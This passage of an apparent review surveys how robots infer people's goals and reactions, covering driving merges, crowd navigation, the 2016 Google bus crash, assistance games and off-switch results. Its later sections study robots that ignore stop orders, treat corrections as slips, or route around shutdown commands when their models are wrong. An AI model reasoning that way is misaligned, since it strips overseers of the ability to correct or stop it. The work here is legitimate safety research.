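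In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) infer another agent's objective from its movements, update the estimate with every new measurement, and compute a band that should contain the agent's future path. In one simulation with 10,000 sampled forecasts, they had 99 per cent confidence that the probability of a path leaving the band was at most 5.31 per cent. This guarantee covers only paths drawn from the robot's belief, so it does not extend to a real agent whom that belief misdescribes.

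The estimate's uncertainty does not show that the model is wrong either. Bianchin and colleagues write that behaviour inconsistent with the model can show up as a shift in the estimate or as increased uncertainty. In their update formulas, however, the gap between the predicted and observed values changes only the estimate. With a fixed noise level, the uncertainty can never grow, however large the gap is. Their tests did not examine this problem, because the simulated agents followed the kind of objective that the method assumed.

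### What the timing of a correction reveals

People also show what they want without being probed, for instance by grabbing a robot arm that is about to do the wrong thing. The usual methods learn from where the person pushes the arm and ignore when they decided to step in. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses recordings of 120 people making 3,585 corrections as each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a matching hole. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong place.

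The researchers trained two models to predict when a person would first correct the arm, one from seven features of its motion and the other only from how efficient its path was. The efficiency model is the usual noisily rational one, in which people become more likely to step in as the motion gets worse. The seven-feature model was better at predicting whether a correction would come, and mostly better at predicting when. Efficiency still mattered for the later corrections, but so did whether the arm was heading straight for the hole. A robot that attributes every correction to inefficiency therefore ignores features that people respond to. An earlier analysis of the same study found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent, so a correction is not always evidence that the robot was wrong.

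Timing helped the robot guess the intended hole as soon as the person took hold of the arm, but only when the data left out corrections made in the last tenth of the movement. With those included, combining timing with the position and direction of the push gave a worse estimate than position and direction alone. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm almost exactly at the hole.

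Wang and colleagues avoided a missing hypothesis by letting the robot consider every point on a 1-centimetre grid around the board. This works because a target position has only two coordinates, so a fine enough grid covers all the possible positions. Designers have no such grid of the reasons people act. If someone pushed the arm away to protect a cup, the robot would still look for the hole that best explained the push.

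## Planning on a wrong prediction of a person's response

A wrong forecast does no harm until the robot acts on it. To see when that happens, the driving example needs values for the outcomes. Suppose merging is worth +1 to the robot if the driver yields and −5 if he doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. If the driver yields with probability p, merging is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5,

so the robot merges when p is above 5/6, or 0.833. This replaces the threshold of 0.7 in the testing example, which was simply an assumption.

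### When an error changes the decision

After the assertive driver has eased off for three distant nudges, the robot predicts that he will yield with probability 0.864. It expects a merge to be worth +0.18, so it merges. He actually yields 20 per cent of the time, so the merge is worth −3.8 on average. If he had eased off only twice, the robot would have predicted 0.829, which is nearly as wrong, but it would have waited and lost nothing.

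| Driver and what the robot has seen | Predicted probability of yielding | True probability | Robot's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, eased off twice | 0.829 | 0.20 | Waits | 0 |
| Assertive, eased off three times | 0.864 | 0.20 | Merges | 3.80 |
| Attentive, ignored one nudge | 0.355 | 0.881 | Waits | 0.28 |
| Attentive, eased off three times | 0.864 | 0.881 | Merges | 0 |

An error does no harm unless it puts the forecast on the other side of 5/6 from the true probability. The expected loss is then six times the distance between the true probability and 5/6, so the size of the forecasting error is a poor guide to the harm. A forecast of 0.75 is harmless for a driver who yields 10 per cent of the time, but a forecast of 0.84 for a driver who yields 80 per cent of the time gives an expected loss of 0.2. Two errors can also cancel out, and in one simulation, covered under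 planning without a hand-specified reward model, a wrong prediction helped the planner.

Even rare dangerous errors can spoil the plan. Suppose the robot merges after three easings and otherwise waits, and that the drivers who aren't assertive are half attentive and half distracted. If more than about one driver in 41 is assertive, the losses from bad merges outweigh the gains from good ones, and the robot would do better never to merge.

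The robot can also make the opposite error and treat a driver who would have yielded as distracted. An attentive driver eases off for three nudges in a row only 68.3 per cent of the time. In the other 31.7 per cent of cases, the robot's forecast stays below 5/6 and it waits, although a merge would have been worth +0.28. This happens even when one of the robot's driver types describes the driver perfectly, because attentive drivers sometimes ignore a nudge. It happens much more often if the driver has an empty lane beside him and moves into it instead of braking, because the robot records this as keeping speed.

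A needless wait reduces the robot's reward by about a thirteenth as much as the bad merge, but the robot is less likely to discover the mistake. After a bad merge, it has seen the driver fail to yield, whereas a needless wait gives it no evidence about the driver's type, because both types behave the same way when the robot stays in its lane.

Waiting can also leave the robot worse off. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes a car on a motorway ramp that must merge before its lane ends and must estimate whether the drivers on the main road are willing to yield. If running out of ramp is worth −1, the robot should merge when p is above 2/3. It would then merge after the driver eases off once, when its forecast is 0.738, and would rely on its model of the driver after seeing much less of him.

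A designer can make the robot more careful by raising the penalty for a failed merge, but too high a penalty stops it from merging at all. With a penalty of L, the robot merges when p is above L/(L + 1). The model never predicts a p above 0.881, even for a driver who is certainly attentive, so the robot never merges if the penalty is above e², or about 7.4.

### Counting on the other driver to react

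The robot's plan to merge ahead of a driver works only if he brakes, and the robot must decide before it sees whether he will. A planner that treats him as a moving obstacle avoids this risk. It forecasts what he will do if the robot stays where it is, and in the example both types then brake with probability 0.119. The planner therefore values merging ahead of him at −4.3 whatever his type, so a mistake about his type cannot lead it to merge ahead. In a lane change shown on a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, such a planner merges behind the human driver instead of ahead.

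*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* describes the moving-obstacle approach as physically safe but defensive. Planning on a person's predicted response is more efficient because some of its plans rely on the person to do something, but those plans can lead to collisions if the reward model is wrong.

Forecasting people's reactions generally improves plans when the forecasts are good. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares several prediction models in the same planner on the same driving scenes. The planner did better when its predictions of other cars depended on its own intended path, and it then did about as well as a version that knew the other cars' recorded future paths. But recorded scenes contain people's reactions only to what the original driver did, so they can't show what happens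 when a planner tries a bolder manoeuvre and the other driver doesn't cooperate.

### Why a robot that ignores reactions can freeze

A robot that ignores people's reactions in a crowd is not even reliably safe. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the frozen robot problem, in which a robot may stop or make unnecessary detours although a workable path usually exists.

One cause is that uncertainty about where people will be grows with time. If the robot knows a walker's speed to within 0.3 metres per second, then five seconds from now the walker could be anywhere along a 3-metre stretch. With several walkers, these stretches can cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to forecast each person's path more precisely. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that this works only when the crowd is sparse enough. If people walk towards the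 robot shoulder to shoulder, even a forecast with no uncertainty leaves no gap, because it doesn't include how they would step aside to let the robot through.

Trautman's alternative is to predict everyone together, including the robot. The method starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path, learned from recordings. It then makes combinations of paths less probable if they bring two people, or a person and the robot, close together. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability of the combination by

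1 − α exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they touch. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in it, and repeats the calculation. There are no reward functions in this model. The multiplying factor carries the assumption that people will make room.

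Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through unscripted crowds of five to thirty people. Over about three months, the researchers completed 488 runs with different planners and with human operators steering the robot remotely. An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within 1 metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

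| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately, ignores reactions to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts people and robot together, one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts people and robot together, several possible goals | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored people's reactions tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, but its movements weren't precise enough. A simpler planner, which only moved straight ahead and slowed down when a collision looked likely, was safe by design but stopped moving when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The joint planner with several goals was nearly as quick as the human operators at most densities.

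The drop in unsafe runs from 63 to 19 per cent overstates the benefit, because the joint planner had more of its runs in thin crowds. Based on the counts Trautman and colleagues give for each band of density, about 32 per cent of the joint planner's runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the other planner. That is still about half the other planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners regularly failed. The operator's presence may also have influenced the crowd.

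People can only make room for a robot they notice. People in the cafeteria hardly noticed the first version of the robot, a low base with a camera and a laptop. The researchers added camera arms to give it the bulk of a human torso, and a head with a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They write that their method assumes its predictions of people are correct, and that this assumption is presumably false. But the robot was slow and had an operator ready to stop it, so a wrong assumption about one person would do little harm. A car merging on a motorway relies on the same kind of cooperation but may be going too fast to stop in time.

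### How a search for the best plan finds the model's errors

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, so the search favors overestimated plans as well as good ones.

Giving the robot more options can make a mistake more likely, even when the model's forecasts are right on average. Suppose the robot can choose among ten gaps in traffic, each in front of a driver who would yield with probability 0.80. Every merge is then worth −0.2. The model's forecast for each gap is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal probability. If the robot considers only one gap, it merges by mistake half the time. If it considers all ten and takes the one with the best forecast, it merges by mistake unless all ten forecasts are too low, which happens about once in a thousand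 times.

The problem is worse if the model's errors follow a pattern, because the search then moves towards the region where the model is most optimistic. In the example, the model assigns a collision risk of 1 to keeping speed, however closely the robot cuts in. Suppose the driver is attentive and the robot can merge 30, 20 or 10 metres ahead of him, with a tighter merge saving a little more time.

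| Distance ahead of the driver | Value if he yields | Predicted probability of yielding | Predicted value | True probability | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.0 | 0.881 | +0.28 | 0.95 | +0.70 |
| 20 m | 1.1 | 0.881 | +0.37 | 0.88 | +0.37 |
| 10 m | 1.2 | 0.881 | +0.46 | 0.60 | −1.28 |

The robot chooses the 10-metre merge, the only one that loses value. A designer who tested the model at 20 metres would have found no error. The fixed-size collision zone that Siebinga and colleagues criticised could cause this kind of error, because it also ignores how quickly two cars are approaching each other.

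A planner also becomes overconfident if it ignores the noise in people's choices, as the 2016 probing planner did during its search. After two easings, such a planner would predict 0.915 and value the merge at +0.49, while the model that includes the noise gives −0.03.

*Contingencies from Observations* (2021) warns of a more extreme version, in which a planner wrongly assumes that it also controls the other agents. In the example, such a planner would choose "the driver brakes" as part of its own plan and merge at once, predicting the full +1. Trautman's crowd planner has a milder form of this optimism, because it follows the single most probable combination of paths and assumes that everyone else will follow their paths in that combination.

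*Contingencies from Observations* proposes planning for several possible responses. At an intersection, its robot enters far enough to see whether the other driver yields, then turns or waits. Suppose the merging robot could likewise start to move over and, if the driver doesn't brake, return to its lane for a reward of −0.5. Merging would then be worth trying whenever p is above 1/3. Against the assertive driver, the attempt would be worth −0.2 instead of −3.8. A wrong model does much less damage to such a plan, provided the robot can still back out once it sees the person's response. A robot can also keep a separate safety fallback, which the section on noticing errors during operation covers.

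### People who react to risk

Some errors in a reward model come from how people handle risk. The noisily rational model averages a gamble's possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and makes the option with the higher average more likely. It can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between a sure $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the sure $100.

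Kwon and colleagues replaced the noisily rational model with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before averaging them. A gain R counts as R^α, with α between 0 and 1, so large gains count for less than their face value. Losses get a similar exponent and a multiplier λ, which is above 1 for people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. A probability p becomes

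w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.6, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 13 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as about 78 per cent. The method then rescales these weights to add up to 1 and applies the usual noisily rational formula to the adjusted averages.

#### The yellow light

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people, recruited online, to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would be late and get a different fine. The light turned red 95 per cent or 5 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied what people knew about this probability and whether they had 8 seconds or unlimited time to decide.

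Between 55 and 80 per cent of people stopped in each of the eight conditions in the 2021 version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues. Stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red, but the worse one when it rarely did. When one option was much better than the other, 93 per cent of answers were optimal, so the noisily rational model fails mainly when the options are close in value.

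The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of its KL divergence from people's choices, where lower is better. Across all conditions, the risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model scored −3.3. The whole difference came from conditions in which the light rarely turned red. In those conditions, the fitted risk-aware model overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it.

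The direction of this error matters for safety. Kwon and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a robot car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver. If the driver is risk-seeking and tries to beat the light, a robot that uses the noisily rational model and predicts he will stop will turn into his path. But the people in the study were more cautious than that model predicted, so a robot using it would have waited too often. Kwon and colleagues tested the dangerous case only with invented distributions of choices.

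The better forecasts might not have changed the robot's decision either. If turning left has the same payoffs as the merge, the robot turns only when it puts the probability that the driver will stop above 0.833. None of the eight shares was that high, so the robot would have waited under both models.

#### Stacking cups with a robot arm

The cup-stacking experiment tested whether better predictions improve the robot's behaviour. A person and a robot arm built a tower together from five cups, and the robot had to guess which cups the person would take. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. The noisily rational model therefore gives the unstable tower a slightly higher probability. Under prospect theory, with points raised to the power α = 0.8 and probabilities left unchanged,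 the unstable tower is worth 8.3 and the stable one 11.0.

Of 50 people who answered an online survey, 84 per cent chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model scored −1.3 and the risk-aware model −8.7. A model that gave each tower a 50 per cent chance would score about −1.4 in natural logarithms, close to the noisily rational model's score.

Ten members of the Stanford community then worked with the real arm, and six of them had used it before. Each had ten practice trials, then built one tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational robot reached for cups that suited the unstable tower, often got in the person's way and had to plan again. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner (t = 2.89) and the arm travelled a shorter distance (t = 2.24). They also rated the work with it as more efficient and marginally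 preferred it.

Kwon and colleagues use the arm's travel distance as a measure of safety, because a robot that interferes with a person has to take longer paths. This measure is indirect, and they did not record collisions or near misses. They also report a t value of 2.24 as significant, but with ten people that falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 2.26. The evidence is better for greater efficiency than for greater safety.

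The accuracy figures also make the risk-aware model look better than it is. Both models were scored on the same choices they were fitted to, and the risk-aware model has five more parameters to match what is often a single percentage. The significance tests used 30 computer-generated samples of the parameters per condition, so a very large t value does not show how well the model would predict new people.

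An appendix reports a fairer test, in which 17 people played two maze games with uncertain rewards. Each person's parameters were fitted to one game and used to predict their moves in the other, and the risk-aware model predicted significantly better. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen avoided a route with a small chance of losing 10 points, although it was better on average. The model predicts both choices for someone who gives too much weight to small probabilities.

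The designer must know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. The researchers set these in their experiments, but a robot car doesn't know how late the oncoming driver is or how much being late matters to him. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters can also make the model overfit when data are scarce. They stress that modelling a person's caution differs from making the robot cautious. A cautious robot would keep clear of every cup the person might want, while theirs predicted which cup the person would choose and took one that helped.

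Risk tolerance can also serve as a person's type. In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022), a risk-averse driver accepts a lower expected reward for a less variable outcome, and a risk-seeking driver does the opposite. Risk-averse drivers keep a greater distance from risk-seeking ones and yield to them more often at intersections, at roundabouts and when merging. The planner has to infer each driver's risk tolerance, which is the same kind of problem as inferring whether a driver is attentive or distracted.

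### The bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car hit a public bus in Mountain View, California, after wrongly predicting that the bus would yield. *Scenes from the streets* (2016), from Waymo, as Google's self-driving car project was later named, gives the company's account of the crash. The car was preparing to turn right from a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. A few weeks earlier, Google had begun teaching its cars to keep to the right edge of such lanes, as human drivers do, so that other traffic could pass. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the car's path, and it stopped.

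After some other vehicles had passed, Google's self-driving car began to angle back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 miles per hour. It had detected a bus approaching from behind but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead. The car's test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. The bus kept going at 15 miles per hour, and the car hit its side. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) reproduces the description that Google filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The description lists damage to the car's left front fender, a wheel and a sensor, and no injuries.

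Google accepted "some responsibility" because there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved. Its engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, then changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often than other vehicles. In the terms of the driving example, they made the forecast depend on the kind of vehicle, a feature it had left out.

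The error may have had a different cause. The bus driver might have wanted to keep to a timetable, which would call for a different reward function. A bus full of standing passengers also can't brake as hard as a car, which limits the driver's options. Waymo suggests that the bus driver assumed the car would stay put. That mistaken belief would violate the assumption in leader–follower planners that the person knows the robot's plan. Predicting that all buses are less likely to yield makes the robot more careful whichever explanation is right. But if Waymo's explanation is right, the car would still make the same mistake with a small van whose driver hadn't realised the car was about to move.

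The simulator can't show which explanation is right, because the simulated buses behave as the engineers programmed them to. A model as good as a human observer would not have prevented the collision either, since the test driver made the same prediction.

Collision records rarely make it easy to tell whether a wrong prediction of a person's response was the cause. Manufacturers testing automated vehicles in California must report within 10 days any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. The California DMV had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026, covering collisions of every cause. A collision is evidence against a model of people's aims only if the car had detected the other road user, had forecast what that person would choose to do, and had relied on the forecast. If the car never detected a pedestrian, or another driver ran into it while it was stopped, a better reward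 function for that person would not have helped.

The description that Google filed in 2016 includes the test driver's belief that the bus would slow or stop, but omits the deciding fact, which is what the software had predicted. Google disclosed that prediction in its own monthly report. To count how often wrong predictions about people cause collisions, regulators would need the car's forecast for each road user involved and the plan it chose as a result.

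## Acting for a person whose wishes were inferred wrongly

The Google car had the right goal but mispredicted the bus. A robot that works for someone infers its goal from that person's behaviour, so the goal itself can be wrong. The person can object, but how much the objection changes the robot's plan depends on the robot's model of the person.

### Assistance games

Dragan argues that a robot should start out uncertain about its reward function and learn it from what the person does, because people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal problem, now usually called an assistance game.

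Two players, a person and a robot, act in a shared world. The game specifies the world's possible states, each player's actions, how actions change the state, and a discount factor. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, which is the robot's hypothesis space, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that scores a state together with both players' actions. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. Both then watch each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot's goal is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. So a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should help them get it, not want coffee itself.

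The person knows θ and the robot doesn't, but they share all other information, so the best joint plan depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner can solve the game as a partially observable Markov decision process, though often a very large one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, also from 2025, as the first method to solve assistance games at scale. AssistanceZero was tested in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

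A person in an assistance game has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot what they want. In one of the 2016 examples, the person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of both. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. If they did the same in the game, the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50. Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it would misinterpret someone who was teaching in this way.

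### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. The robot in the paper doesn't know U, the value of its plan to the person. It can propose the plan and wait for the person's decision, act without waiting (for example, by disabling the switch), or switch itself off.

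| Robot's choice | Value if the person presses the switch | Value if the person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Act without waiting | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a robot car plans to take the motorway. It is 97 per cent sure that its passenger wants the fastest route, which makes the plan worth +1, and 3 per cent sure that he wants to avoid motorways, which makes it worth −1. Acting without waiting is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If the car waits for the passenger to approve or block the plan, and he always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.97, because he blocks the plan exactly when it is bad for him and a blocked plan is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good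 or bad, even if it is almost certain that the plan is good.

People make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that waiting beats the better alternative by

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

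Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan worth U go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. When Δ is negative, the robot doesn't wait.

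Suppose the passenger gives the wrong order 5 per cent of the time, as a noisily rational person would with β = 2.94. Waiting is now worth 0.97 × 0.95 − 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.92, less than the 0.94 for acting at once. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should wait only if it is more likely to be wrong about the plan than the passenger is to give a wrong order. Here those probabilities are 3 per cent and 5 per cent, both taken from the robot's own model.

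Making the robot less certain isn't enough to solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian value. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many plans to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small rate of error can remove an assistant's incentive to defer. A digital assistant is considering a hotel for Alice, whose value for it could be anything from −10 to 90 with equal probability. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading. An answer could mislead because the assistant misheard Alice or because she was lying, even to herself. Neth points out that an ideal reasoner never expects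 to lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself, so it will always listen but won't always obey. Even listening isn't guaranteed if the assistant gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will update its belief correctly.

A robot doesn't always have a reason to wait for a person's approval, even if the person is perfectly rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), only the user knows which version of an operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version its code fits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version, where the wrong code would crash the computer, even though this also blocks code that would have worked. The pair can do better if the assistant sometimes runs the code without asking.

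### An order to stop that changes too little

Now suppose that the car is on the motorway and the passenger says "stop" because he feels ill. Neither wish in the robot's model covers illness. The model expects "stop" 5 per cent of the time under A, as a slip or a joke, and 95 per cent of the time under B. After the order, the robot's belief in A is

(0.97 × 0.05) / (0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95) = 0.63.

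The robot expects carrying on to be worth 0.63 − 0.37 = +0.26, so it carries on. If carrying on is worth −1 to the passenger, the robot has overestimated its value by 1.26.

The robot updated correctly and treated the order as strong evidence, cutting the odds on A from 32:1 to 1.7:1. But Bayes' rule can only move belief between the listed wishes, as it did with the assertive driver, and the only listed wish that explains the order started with a probability of 3 per cent. The robot obeys a first "stop" only if its belief in A was below 0.95 before the order.

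| Change to the model | Belief in A after "stop" | Expected value of carrying on | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | +0.26 | Carries on |
| "Stop" happens 0.5 per cent of the time under A | 0.15 | −0.71 | Stops |
| Carrying on is worth −2 under B | 0.63 | −0.11 | Stops |
| 3 per cent of the belief moves from A to "some other reason to stop", which works like B | 0.45 | −0.10 | Stops |

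The last change works even though the robot still doesn't know about the illness. The designer only has to allow for a passenger who wants to stop for a reason not on the list.

Repeating the order also helps. A second "stop" lowers the belief in A to 0.08, and the car stops, provided that the model treats the two orders as independent evidence. A car that takes the first order as a joke might expect the passenger to repeat it, which would make the second order weaker evidence. A car that starts with a belief of 0.999 in A needs three orders. Each uneventful motorway trip can raise that belief, so the car may become harder to stop the longer it serves the same passenger.

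### Obedience and missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives one case in which a robot should obey a person and one in which it shouldn't. A car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the reward the robot earns minus the reward it would have earned by always obeying. They prove that a robot with a correct model and a correct belief never has a negative advantage on average, and that following every order is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. As this robot learns, it follows fewer orders, until it obeys only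 when the order is the best action.

They then tested what happens when the model is wrong. In each simulated round, the robot had ten possible actions with random values for ten features, and the person's weights on those features were also random. The simulated person was noisily rational with β = 0.5 (the paper uses the inverse, 2). The robot used the weights that made the orders so far most probable, with no prior belief about them.

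| Robot's features | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower than with the correct model | Can be negative |
| Correct | Falls as the robot learns | Positive, rising to its maximum |
| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher than with the correct model | Positive, still reaches its maximum |

Missing features make a robot disobedient because no setting of its weights can account for some orders. With one feature and ten random actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever be best, so the robot treats an order for any of the other eight as a mistake. With ten features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so the robot can treat any order as possibly correct. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

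Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the weights. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot of this kind would follow a person's first order, the one that uses the most probable weights will also follow it. In the motorway example, if the 97 per cent came only from the designer's starting belief, such a robot would choose B after one "stop" and obey. A wrong β only rescales the weights, so it doesn't change this robot's actions, but it can change those of a robot that averages over its whole belief.

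The robot can use this tendency to follow the first order to test its own features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should almost always pass this check. If it often fails, it probably lacks a feature, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this check raised the reward of robots with missing features and did not lower it when none were missing.

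These results come from simulated people who were noisily rational in exactly the way the robot assumed. Each round was independent of the last, so no action could do lasting damage. The results are good evidence of which way missing features shift a robot's behavior, but they don't show how often real users would be better off with an obedient robot.

### Carey's objection

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in the robot's reward functions can remove its incentive to accept correction. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

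Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot always prefers the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1, and it treats an order to take the safe action as one of the person's rare slips. The error coincides with a true value of −50 in 5 per cent of all cases, for an average loss of 2.5. The person can't make up for that loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

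Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot ignores that too. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the command isn't available, the faulty robot takes that route. Rewarding it for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the command lowers its reward. If avoiding the command raises its reward even slightly, the robot avoids it.

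The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot's belief about the person's reward is correct. Carey chose the error rate and the loss of 50, so the example shows that a misspecified assistance game can fail in this way, but not how often this would happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and they listed misspecification as future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still gives calibrated uncertainty and informative human decisions as conditions for the result.

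One reply is that Carey's robot should also have given some probability to a sign error, because an order to stop could then have revealed it. Carey answers that the designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A more limited form of uncertainty can still help. In the motorway example, a 3 per cent allowance for unlisted reasons was enough to make the robot stop.

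Another reply is the ten-order check by Milli and colleagues. Carey points out that the check depends on other parts of the robot's model being correct. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. If the person chooses the good one every time, the robot concludes that its model predicts perfectly, and then keeps performing the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot passes the check and never shuts down.

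Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and Carey thinks designers could build such a system within an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach and proves that a small set of built-in utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. Designers would still have to implement those utilities correctly, but that is much less to get right than a full model of what a person wants.

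Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, raises a related objection. A robot that is uncertain about its goal can do better than defer forever by watching people until it has learned all it can. After that, it learns nothing new from an order to stop. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right goal, because it will do what the person wants. But if its hypothesis space left out the right goal, it will be confident in a wrong one and have no remaining reason to obey. The objection is therefore most serious in the misspecified cases that worry Carey.

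There may also be no single reward function for the robot to find. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state but is wrong about which of two switches leads there. Any reward function that the supervisor would accept makes the robot press the wrong switch. This example depends on rewarding switch presses, because a reward for reaching the safe state would still be correct despite the supervisor's mistake. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that being uncertain about which utility function a person has isn't the same as being uncertain whether they have one at all.

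### Correcting a robot in one round

A person may be unable to correct a robot in the short term even if their wish is on the robot's list and they never make a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

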